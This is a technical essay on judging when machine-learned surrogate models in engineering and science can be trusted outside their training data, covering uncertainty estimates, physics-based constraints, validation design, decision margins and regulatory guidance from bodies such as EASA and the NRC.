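On the curve, split conformal prediction covered about half of all cases, as expected if it worked inside the training range and almost never outside it. GeoQ did much better, but the figures imply that it covered only about 53% of the cases it flagged as unsupported. The training range is half of the test range, so GeoQ counted at most a small strip beyond it as supported. The flag was useful here because it separated reliable estimates from unreliable ones.

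It was less useful for the weather, where every case counted as supported and coverage still missed the target by about five percentage points. For the shock wave, every method's coverage exceeded the target, probably because the error is close to zero everywhere except along the boundary between the gases. The ensemble's estimates also correlated more strongly with the errors there than GeoQ's did (0.65 against 0.50).

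Coverage depends strongly on the number of clusters the data are divided into. On the chaotic equation, it was 55% with two clusters, 87% with five and 81% with twenty. With two, each copy of the surrogate learns from too little data to resemble the original. With twenty, the held-out clusters lie so close to the remaining data that g is fitted to few large distances. An engineer has no errors from the application to use in choosing this number. Training the copies for the shock-wave problem took 12.5 hours in all, compared with one hour for split conformal prediction.

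Beyond the last data point, GeoQ relies on error growing with distance as it did when clusters inside the data were left out. For example, the ReLU network that learned x² between −1 and 1 continues in a straight line beyond that range. If a copy is trained without the data above 0.5, its error at x = 1 is 0.25. The full network has the same error at x = 1.5, which is also 0.5 past its data, so the estimate is right. For x³, the two errors are 0.5 and 0.875, so the estimate is too low, because the curve bends more sharply further out.

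The support score doesn't detect this because it compares displacements and spacings, not the location of the new condition. For a beam tested at loads of 1 to 5 kN, leaving out the heaviest loads trains the network on errors 1 kN beyond the remaining data. A prediction at 6 kN is also 1 kN beyond the data, so it can count as supported even if the steel yields at 5.5 kN.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that GeoQ measures error only against the source of its data, so a surrogate trained on simulations still needs a separate estimate of the gap between simulation and reality.

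## Extending the range with physical structure and new data

When the interval at a new condition is infinite, or too uncertain to trust, an engineer can try to make the prediction depend less on extrapolation. Known physics sometimes lets the engineer express the new condition as one that the data already cover. A few well-chosen simulations or measurements can extend the data to cover it.

### Dimensionless variables

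Whether a condition lies outside the data depends on the variables used to describe it. Suppose engineers tow smooth spheres 1 to 5 cm wide through water at 0.5 to 3 m/s and measure the drag. They then want the drag on a 30 cm sphere moving through air at 6 m/s. The diameter, the speed and the fluid are all outside the data. But the drag on a smooth sphere moving far below the speed of sound is

F = C(Re) × ½ρv² × πD²/4, with Re = vD/ν,

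where ρ is the fluid's density, ν its kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density), v the speed and D the diameter. The drag coefficient C depends only on the Reynolds number, Re. With ν = 10⁻⁶ m²/s for water and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s for air, the experiments cover Reynolds numbers from 5,000 to 150,000, and the new sphere has a Reynolds number of 120,000. A 5 cm sphere in water at 2.4 m/s has the same one. If its drag is 2.8 N, C is 0.5, and the drag on the large sphere in air is 0.76 N.

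At 30 m/s the large sphere's Reynolds number is 600,000, so predicting its drag is a real extrapolation. Around 300,000, the air close to a smooth sphere becomes turbulent and C drops to 0.2 or less, so keeping C at 0.5 would predict more than twice the actual drag.

The method also assumes that the list of variables is complete. A 5 mm sphere moving through air at 300 m/s has a Reynolds number of 100,000, well inside the range of the data, but it is moving at close to the speed of sound and its drag coefficient is well above 0.5. Roughness also matters because it makes the drop in C happen at a lower Reynolds number, so changing variables does not help with the softball whose surface nobody measured.

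### Climate-invariant inputs

Climate modellers have applied the same idea to networks that represent clouds, turbulence and radiation, which vary over distances too small for a global model's grid. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 K colder than a reference climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer than the reference.

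One input is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. The maximum vapour that air can hold rises by about 7% per kelvin, or roughly 70% over 8 K, so the warm planet has humidities that never occur on the cold one. Beucler and colleagues replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface, and rescaled the heat flux from evaporation by the dryness of the air just above the surface.

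The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴ for models trained on the cold ocean planet. The last column is for a cold planet with continents.

| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

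A network trained directly on the warm planet with the original inputs had an error of 362 there, so the transformed inputs removed most of the extra error from extrapolating 8 K. They also reduced the error on the planet with continents, but plain linear regression was still more accurate. For extrapolation from continents to ocean, they raised the network's error from 247 to 312. One known weakness of the transformation is that evaporation over land does not follow the scaling that works over the sea.

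Beucler and colleagues chose inputs whose individual distributions barely change with warming, and note that this is necessary but not sufficient. The inputs can still occur in new combinations, which would be hidden extrapolation. The relationship between the inputs and the output also has to stay the same, and checking that requires outputs from the warmer climate.

*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) uses a network to learn the transformation. The network compresses the inputs from both climates, with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the compressed versions, and is trained on outputs from the cooler climate only. With 4 K of surface warming, it explained 53% of the variance on average, compared with 46% for a network given Beucler and colleagues' humidity and buoyancy inputs and 26% for one given the original inputs. All three explained 72% to 75% in the cooler climate, so a substantial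 loss remains. The learned transformation also varied more between training runs than the hand-designed one. The method needs inputs from the warmer climate, which would have to come from a climate model or from observations adjusted for warming.

Observations allow a partial check. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trains climate models' learned components on the cooler season and tests them on the warmer one. The results are a useful guide to how models trained on 1979–1988 perform on 2019–2025, but only in regions where the climate-change signal is strong enough.

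### Conservation laws and symmetries

A conservation law rules out some wrong answers but usually leaves many others. Suppose 100 kW of heat enters a cooled duct and leaves either through the wall or with the outflowing air. A surrogate that predicts 60 kW through the wall and 40 kW with the air conserves energy exactly. If the true figures are 80 and 20 kW, both predictions are wrong by 20 kW. The law reduces two unknowns to one, which must still be learned from data. Beucler and colleagues describe an earlier climate network that obeyed conservation laws to within machine precision and still made large errors in a warmer climate.

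A symmetry can do more, because it maps new conditions exactly onto old ones. The lift of a symmetric wing at −5° is minus its lift at 5°, so measurements at positive angles also cover the negative ones. But if the data stop at 10°, the symmetry doesn't help predict the lift at 20°, where the wing may stall.

A prediction can also respect symmetry and still be wrong. A model with one output per input can predict that a compressed beam stays straight above its buckling load. The straight shape passes a check on mirror symmetry and satisfies the equations of static balance, but it is unstable.

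### A physical functional form

Another way to constrain a model outside its data is to build it around a formula with the right limiting behaviour. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, did this for interatomic potentials, starting from a formula for covalent materials that dates from the 1980s. The energy of a bond between two atoms a distance r apart is

V = f(r) [V_R(r) − b V_A(r)],

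where V_R is repulsion, V_A is attraction, f switches the interaction off smoothly at long range, and b is the bond order. For an isolated pair of atoms, b is 1. As an atom gains neighbours, its limited number of electrons has to serve more bonds, so each bond weakens and b falls towards 0. Kohata's model learns how b depends on the positions of the surrounding atoms, but its form fixes both limits. In a very dense material the attraction fades and repulsion dominates, so the material resists further compression even if the training data contain nothing so dense.

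Kohata compared this potential with an atomic cluster expansion, the flexible type of potential for which Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested extrapolation grades. Both were trained on the same carbon dataset, and both reproduced the structure of liquid carbon at 50 GPa. At 500 and 1,000 GPa, the simulation box collapsed to an unphysically small volume with the cluster expansion. Simulations with the new potential stayed stable and agreed well with quantum-mechanical simulations.

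For silicon, the two potentials and a third based on Gaussian processes had similar average force errors, between 76 and 83 meV/Å. Kohata then relaxed 2,000 random arrangements of eight atoms to nearby energy minima. The cluster expansion wrongly predicted that some dense arrangements were more stable than the diamond structure, and the Gaussian-process potential made the same error for some arrangements with all atoms at least 3.6 Å apart. All four trained versions of the new potential correctly predicted that the diamond structure was the most stable.

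A potential whose formula has the correct limits can still be inaccurate between them. After training on only 302 arrangements of graphene and diamond, the new potential gave smooth energy curves for other carbon crystals but misplaced the energy minima of two of them. None of the three silicon potentials correctly predicted the energy needed to pull a single atom off a surface. In a test on an organic molecule, with training data at 300 K and test data at 1200 K, the new potential's force error was 118 meV/Å, compared with 187 for the cluster expansion and 63 for MACE, a network that passes information between neighbouring atoms and has no such formula. When test conditions differ moderately from the training data, a more expressive model can improve accuracy more than a physical form does.

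### Using the equation or new measurements for each prediction

When making a prediction, an engineer may know the governing equation or have a few sensors on the system. In *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how much either helps. They trained neural operators on smooth input functions and then used them on rougher ones. When they trained on rough functions and tested on smooth ones, the error stayed small.

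The two problems were a diffusion–reaction equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which steep fronts form. For each new input, Zhu and colleagues continued training the operator, either to reduce the residual (the amount by which its prediction violated the equation) or to match the solution at a few points, using values from a numerical solution as the measurements.

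| Method | Diffusion–reaction error | Burgers error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural operator, unchanged | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Neural operator trained on the equation in advance | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| New network fitted to the equation for each input | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Neural operator adjusted with the equation for each input | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Neural operator adjusted with 20 measurements | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Neural operator adjusted with 200 measurements | 1.3% | 3.1% |
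| Gaussian process through 200 measurements, no operator | 0.6% | 12.8% |

Training on the equation in advance did not help outside the training data, because it enforced the equation only for smooth inputs, not rough ones. Enforcing the equation for the new input reduced the error by a factor of 33 in one problem and about 5 in the other. Most of that gain comes from solving the equation again, since a new network that had never seen the training data also did well. The pretrained operator mainly supplies a better starting point, and solving again loses part of the surrogate's speed. The error reductions are somewhat optimistic because Zhu and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the lowest error on the test functions.

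With only 20 measurements, the pretrained operator was far more accurate than a Gaussian process without it, whose error was 35% for diffusion–reaction and 43% for Burgers. Zhu and colleagues got better results by fitting the new measurements together with the original training data than by fitting the new measurements alone, which can make the network forget what it learned. Even with these adjustments, error grew as the inputs moved further from the training data. When they made the inputs progressively rougher for a third equation, which describes transport by a flow, the error rose from 8.8% to 25.6% for the unchanged operator, from 3.2% to 7.2% after adjustment with 100 measurements, and from 0.9% to 3.2% after adjustment with the equation.

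*Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) learned an operator in advance, then adjusted it for each case, and used this method to transfer between Reynolds numbers. In *DeepONet as a Multi-Operator Extrapolation Model*, Zhang, Moya and colleagues (2025) pretrain one network on several kinds of equation, then adjust it to a new task using that task's equation.

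A small residual is weaker evidence than it looks. Take the equation

u′ = 2(u − cos t) − sin t, with u(0) = 1,

whose solution is u = cos t. Suppose a network satisfies it everywhere except for a constant residual of 0.001. Its error is then 0.0005(e²ᵗ − 1), which is 0.003 at t = 1 and 11 at t = 5, where the true solution is never larger than 1. The equation amplifies small disturbances, so a tiny violation leads to a large error.

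A residual of zero shows only that the prediction satisfies the chosen equations. The electrochemical reactor's equations leave out boiling, so adjusting its surrogate to satisfy them at 900 K would bring the surrogate closer to the reference model but not to the real reactor. Measurements of the real system can reveal such an omission if there is a sensor where the missing physics has an effect.

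### Adding training data where the model will be used

The network that learned x² between −1 and 1 was wrong by about 4 at x = 3. With one new value at x = 3, predicting between 1 and 3 becomes interpolation. A straight line between those two points is wrong by at most 1, by the bound h²M/8 with h = 2 and M = 2.

In a problem with many inputs, it is hard to tell which new conditions matter. Active learning chooses them from a set of candidates using an uncertainty estimate, such as the extrapolation grade. The candidates often come from running the model itself, so a biased model may never reach the conditions that the real system does.

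Wong and Yang measured this effect with a foundation potential trained on solid crystals. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a small new dataset) for a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved lithium and cobalt salts. In the naive procedure, they ran five separate 1-nanosecond simulations with the original potential, then produced the new training data with quantum-mechanical calculations on up to 50 snapshots. In the iterative procedure, they ran one 5-nanosecond simulation, fine-tuning the potential after every nanosecond and continuing with the new version.

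| Snapshots used | Energy error, naive | Energy error, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 meV/atom | 21.2 meV/atom |
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

These errors are on 22 structures that Wong and Yang generated separately. With the naive procedure, five times as much data brought no improvement. The original potential made the oxygen–hydrogen bonds too flexible, so its snapshots contained a wider spread of bond lengths than the accurate liquid has. One round of fine-tuning tightened the bonds and moved the simulation to more realistic arrangements, which provided training data for the next round. Force errors were nearly identical for the two procedures, so a developer who checked only forces would have missed the difference.

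In a 9-nanosecond simulation, the naive potential produced two false reactions in which hydrogen left an oxygen atom and joined a chlorine. The reactions were not visible in the total energy because they changed it by less than the ordinary thermal fluctuations. No bonds broke in the simulation with the iterative potential.

The iterative procedure can also miss some atomic arrangements because it follows a single starting arrangement. A cluster of lithium, cobalt and chlorine that was missing from the training data formed in the long simulation and lasted 7 nanoseconds. The iterative potential underestimated the forces on the cluster's chlorine atoms. The naive potential, trained on data from five starting arrangements, was more accurate for this cluster. Wong and Yang recommend several independent starts and at least two rounds of fine-tuning. All the new data came from quantum-mechanical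 calculations, so fine-tuning cannot correct errors in those calculations.

### Choosing a validation experiment

New measurements can also be used to check the model, but even an accurate experiment may be irrelevant to the intended prediction. Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, choose an experiment by its sensitivities, or how strongly its result depends on each model parameter. They calculate the sensitivities of the quantity of interest under the conditions of use, then search the feasible experiments for the one whose sensitivities are most similar. They use a second search to choose what to measure and where. This method gives a design before the experiment, whereas Oliver and colleagues had given similar advice in words, to be checked afterwards.

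One of their examples is a sphere moving vertically through air, with drag proportional to speed. The distance that such a sphere falls from rest in a time t is

gτ [t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and τ is the mass divided by the drag constant. Suppose the prediction concerns a light sphere with t/τ = 3. If the true drag constant is twice the assumed one, the sphere falls 39% less far than predicted. Now suppose the laboratory drops a heavy sphere with t/τ = 0.03. The same mistake changes the distance by 1%, and the model would pass. A lighter sphere, or a longer drop, can bring t/τ up to 3 in the laboratory, and the mistake would then be obvious. The velocities of Humboldt Glacier in 2007 were an insensitive test of this kind, since every value of the friction exponent fitted them almost equally well.

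The best experiment depends on the quantity to be predicted as well as on the conditions. In Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues' other example, the transport of a pollutant, changing that quantity changes which experiment is most useful.

The sensitivities come from the model under test, so they cannot include an effect that the model leaves out. Drag is proportional to speed only at low Reynolds numbers, and at high ones it grows roughly with the square of the speed. A test with a tiny sphere sinking slowly through oil could match t/τ = 3 exactly and confirm the model, but the model would fail for a fast sphere in air at the same t/τ. Comparing the Reynolds numbers of the two cases would reveal the difference.

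## Deciding when to rely on a model outside its validation domain

An error estimate for an untested condition becomes useful when someone compares it with the error a decision can tolerate. The model and its data don't determine that tolerance. In *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation*, Shaw, Luckring and colleagues treat validation as a measurement of how far a model's output is from experimental results, and treat whether that is close enough as a separate judgement.

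### One prediction, two limits

Suppose engineers attach electronic modules to a liquid-cooled metal plate. They have thousands of layouts to compare, so they use a surrogate to predict the temperature at the hottest point of a module. For the chosen layout at a heat load of 400 W, the surrogate predicts 91°C. Two products will use this layout, one with module A, which can tolerate 125°C, and one with module B, which can tolerate only 95°C.

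The engineers first write down the conditions in which the model was built and tested, and those in which it will be used. This step is part of the first four of 16 recommendations that Jakeman, Barba and colleagues make for learned models in science. Those four are to state the prior knowledge and the model's purpose, to specify the verification, calibration, validation and application domains, to choose the quantities of interest carefully, and to select and document the model's structure. For the cold plate, listing the domains is enough to reveal the problem, because the training simulations go up to 400 W but the five experiments stop at 300 W.

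A list of inputs won't reveal a physical effect that appears only at the higher load. To identify such effects, nuclear engineers developed the phenomena identification and ranking table, which Shaw and colleagues adapt for choosing validation experiments. A panel of experts lists everything that could affect the quantity of interest and ranks the entries by importance. Shaw and colleagues warn that the experts may be biased and can list only what they know. For the cold plate, a competent panel would list boiling, since a half-and-half mixture of water and glycol boils at about 107°C.

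The error estimate adds the gap between surrogate and simulation to the gap between simulation and experiment. To find the first gap, the engineers run the simulation on 19 layouts drawn at random from those they intend to compare at 400 W. The largest difference is 1.5 K, and by the conformal rule the difference for a new layout from the same source has a 95% probability of being no larger. The second gap was 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 2.8 K at loads of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 W. Roy and Oberkampf's regression extends it to 4.1 K at 400 W, so the total uncertainty U is 5.6 K.

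The margin M is the distance from the prediction to the limit. The US nuclear weapons laboratories compare M with the uncertainty U under the name "quantification of margins and uncertainties", and the ratio M/U is a convenient summary.

| | Limit | Margin M | M/U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 125°C | 34 K | 6.1 | accept |
| Module B | 95°C | 4 K | 0.7 | do not accept |

The ratio also shows how wrong the error estimate can be before the decision changes. For module A, the real error would have to be six times the estimate. This matters because the 4.1 K estimate comes from a straight-line trend that no experiment above 300 W has confirmed.

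But the ratio of 6.1 overstates module A's margin. If the plate got hot enough to boil the coolant, neither the simulation nor the five experiments would describe the cooling, and the 5.6 K figure would no longer apply. The relevant margin is the 16 K between 91°C and the boiling point, which gives a ratio of 2.9. This is conservative because the metal touching the coolant is cooler than the module. The engineers can still accept the prediction.

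The engineers have four options for module B. They could run the simulation itself, which removes the surrogate's 1.5 K contribution to the uncertainty. If the simulation gives 90.5°C, the upper end of the range is 94.6°C. That passes by only 0.4 K, and only if the straight-line trend holds, so it would be a poor basis for approving a product. They could run an experiment at 400 W, which would replace the trend with a measurement. They could also limit the load to 350 W, which brings the application closer to the experiments and widens the margin. With coolant at 31°C, the prediction falls to 83.5°C and U to 5.1 K, so the upper end is 88.6°C. Finally, they could reject module B.

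### How large the ratio should be

A margin-to-uncertainty ratio (M/U) just above 1 is often too low. When a test costs €5,000 and a failure in service costs €1 million, the test is worth its price if it reduces the probability of failure by more than 0.5 percentage points. At M/U = 1, a 95% interval ends at the limit and may leave up to a 5% probability of exceeding it. If the errors were normally distributed, M/U = 1.3 would give a failure probability of 0.5%. Outside the validation domain nobody knows the shape of the distribution, so requiring a ratio of 2 or 3 is a matter of judgement. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) recommends matching the rigour of the assessment to the importance of the decision and telling decision makers which uncertainties the analysis leaves out.

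Some decisions don't involve a limit. If the engineers only want to know which of two layouts runs cooler, the relevant error is the error in the predicted temperature difference. The simulation's mismatch with reality probably shifts both predictions by similar amounts, so a surrogate that is too inaccurate to approve module B may still be good enough to rank designs.

Extending the mismatch from 300 to 400 W was defensible partly because the simulation conserves energy and solves known equations for heat flow. A network trained directly on measurements does not have this physics built in. Jakeman and colleagues state that, for purely learned models, methods for estimating the uncertainty due to model structure still need significant research. Until those methods exist, U is unreliable for such a model outside the range of its data, and it is sensible to use the model there only when the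 margin is wide or new measurements are taken at the point of use.

### Handing control to the reference model

A large optimisation has too many cases, and a simulation that contains a surrogate has too many steps, for anyone to make this comparison by hand each time. A program can do part of it by calculating a warning score for each case, such as an extrapolation grade or the disagreement within an ensemble, and running the reference model if the score exceeds a threshold.

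This costs time. If the surrogate is k times faster than the reference model and the program hands over a share p of the cases, the average time per case, relative to the reference model, is 1/k + p. The speed-up is therefore

1 / (1/k + p).

The table applies this to the Humboldt Glacier hybrid, to a surrogate that is 100 times faster than its reference model, and to the corrosion surrogate.

| Surrogate | No cases handed over | 1% | 10% | 50% |
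|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier hybrid | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 50 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Corrosion surrogate | 24,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If a fraction p of cases is handed over, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/p, however fast the surrogate is. A 1% handover rate hardly slows the glacier hybrid but removes more than 99% of the corrosion surrogate's speed advantage. Switching cancels the gain when p reaches 1 − 1/k, where k is the speed-up without handovers. For the hybrid, that is about 80%. The check also takes time, and using a five-member ensemble cuts k to a fifth, which matters most when the handover rate is low.

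The threshold determines p, and a threshold that seems reasonable for one location can be far too strict for a whole system. Suppose 3% of the atoms in a familiar material exceed the CALM grade's limit of 1, independently of each other, and a single flagged atom sends a 100-atom arrangement to the quantum-mechanical calculation. Then 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, of the arrangements are sent there, which removes almost all of the speed-up. The limit for handing over an arrangement therefore has to be higher than the limit for calling an atom unusual.

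In a simulation over time, unfamiliar cases also tend to occur one after another. For the alloy with 40% tantalum, the training data end at 9 µs and the run ends at 24 µs. If a program switched to the solver at 9 µs and stayed there, the solver would compute 62.5% of the simulated time and the speed-up would be 1.6. Adding the solver's results to the training data can lower the handover rate in later runs, as it did for the aluminium potential.

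A controller that must respond within a second cannot run the reference model in time, so it needs a different fallback, such as a simple conservative formula or a safe shutdown. A report on the website of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes an architecture in which monitors limit an AI system and recovery paths handle faults and failures.

Switching from the surrogate to the reference model removes only the surrogate's error relative to that model. At 400 W the cold-plate simulation is also extrapolating beyond the experiments, and switching to it does not reduce the 4.1 K.

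### Standards and regulation

Under the OECD's long-standing validation principles, a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity or other properties from its structure must have a defined domain of applicability to be used in regulation. The principles do not specify how to draw the domain's boundary, and different methods can put the same compound on different sides of it.

Mechanical engineering has no equivalent for learned models. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) lists standards for solid mechanics, fluid dynamics and heat transfer, and medical devices on its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page, but for machine learning it lists only a subcommittee. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) likewise note in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* that the evidence for a surrogate's credibility has no standard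 form yet.

The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has proposed a framework for assessing the credibility of learned models that predict physical values. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* sets out axioms that any credible model must satisfy, and the reviewer asks whether the evidence reasonably demonstrates each one. This was a conference presentation, so it shows the direction of the work but is not binding.

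Barna Szabó, writing for the simulation-software company ESRD, has a different objection to the existing ASME and NASA standards. He argues that they require evidence that the right activities took place, but that complying with them does not establish whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. ESRD has an interest in this argument, but the cold plate example supports it, because the engineers could document every step perfectly and module B would still fail.

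The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most specific guidance on surrogates. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, applies all its machine learning objectives to surrogates and adds two. The applicant should record the accuracy of the reference model, and should identify, document and mitigate the uncertainty the surrogate adds. If the surrogate completely replaces the reference model, the surrogate's accuracy should match the credibility of that model, or the applicant must compensate for the difference. EASA is less concerned about a surrogate used only to help optimise a design while the reference model supplies the final results.

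The applicant also defines an operational design domain, the conditions under which the model is meant to work. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, which helps exclude hidden extrapolation. In exceptional cases a range may be wider than the system needs, to improve the model's performance. This makes sense because a wider range moves the edge of the data away from the conditions of use.

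EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain and the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters. Ten parameters with five bands each give 1,125 pairs of bands, compared with about 9.8 million combinations of all ten. Covering pairs is feasible, but it can miss an error that occurs only when three parameters take unusual values together.

In operation, the system should monitor and record whether its inputs stay inside the domain in both range and distribution, whether its outputs stay within set performance boundaries, and whether its confidence is high enough. Moving an approved model to new conditions, such as a different airport, requires revisiting the domain's boundaries, collecting data that cover the differences and repeating the verification.

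EASA describes these objectives as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and more automated systems (EASA, 2026).

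In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented both texts as proposals. According to the paper, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Rerunning the final design in the reference model is doubtful as an independent check, because the surrogate learned from that model and shares its errors. A physical test would be more clearly independent.

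Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did a trial review of an AI application for purifying the liquid sodium in a test facility. They wanted to know, for example, how the system decides that a sensor is faulty. They suggest a checklist of qualitative acceptance criteria, and leave for future work how to derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on system safety. That derivation sets the tolerable error in the cold-plate example.

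The reactor maker Westinghouse (2023) distinguishes applicability from predictive capability, which a single accuracy figure would not separate. Applicability is how relevant the validation evidence is to the intended use, and predictive capability is the accuracy one can expect over the application domain.

### Confining the model or extrapolating

Most of this guidance favours keeping a learned model within conditions that someone has tested. The National Research Council states the underlying principle that a validation assessment gives direct information about accuracy only in the domain the observations cover. Software can also enforce a boundary around the tested conditions, and a regulator can inspect it.

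The opposing view is that models are often needed precisely to predict beyond the data. Engineers who could test a system under the conditions of interest would often have little need for a prediction. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which works on US nuclear weapons, lists sparse data and the need for "extrapolation beyond the space of available data" among the ways its work differs from that of industry and academia.

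Shaw and colleagues discuss measures of how much of a model's operating range the experiments have tested. The designers of one such measure count extrapolation against the model and prefer tests spread widely over the range. Shaw and colleagues reply that extrapolation can be reasonable where the output is linear in the inputs, and that it may be better to place tests close together near a bifurcation or a jump. As the steel beam example showed, though, linear data justify extrapolation only if the engineer also knows roughly where the linearity ends.

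Whether a prediction falls inside the validation domain also depends on the variables used to define that domain. If heat load is the only variable, a new cold plate at 250 W is inside. If coolant flow, inlet temperature, surface finish and mounting pressure are included too, five experiments enclose almost none of the range of possible conditions. Either way, as the National Research Council points out, someone who knows the system has to judge which differences matter.

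I think the disagreement arises mostly from differences in what supports a model besides its data. Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than the current data show. The National Research Council gives the example of a particle-transport code that is based on well-understood physics and that developers have tested against thousands of experiments, so it is possible to make a case for using it over a broad range of conditions. A purely learned model has much less support beyond its training range, so confining it to that range is the better default. A learned formula inside trusted equations falls in between, because the formula may still be interpolating when the system as a whole is extrapolating.

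Refusing to predict often doesn't remove the need to decide. A coastal town choosing the height of a sea wall must assume some sea level for 2100, and every available figure is an extrapolation, including one from a straight line fitted to past tide-gauge readings. The engineers with the cold plate can avoid extrapolating by capping the load at 350 W, but the town can't avoid it.
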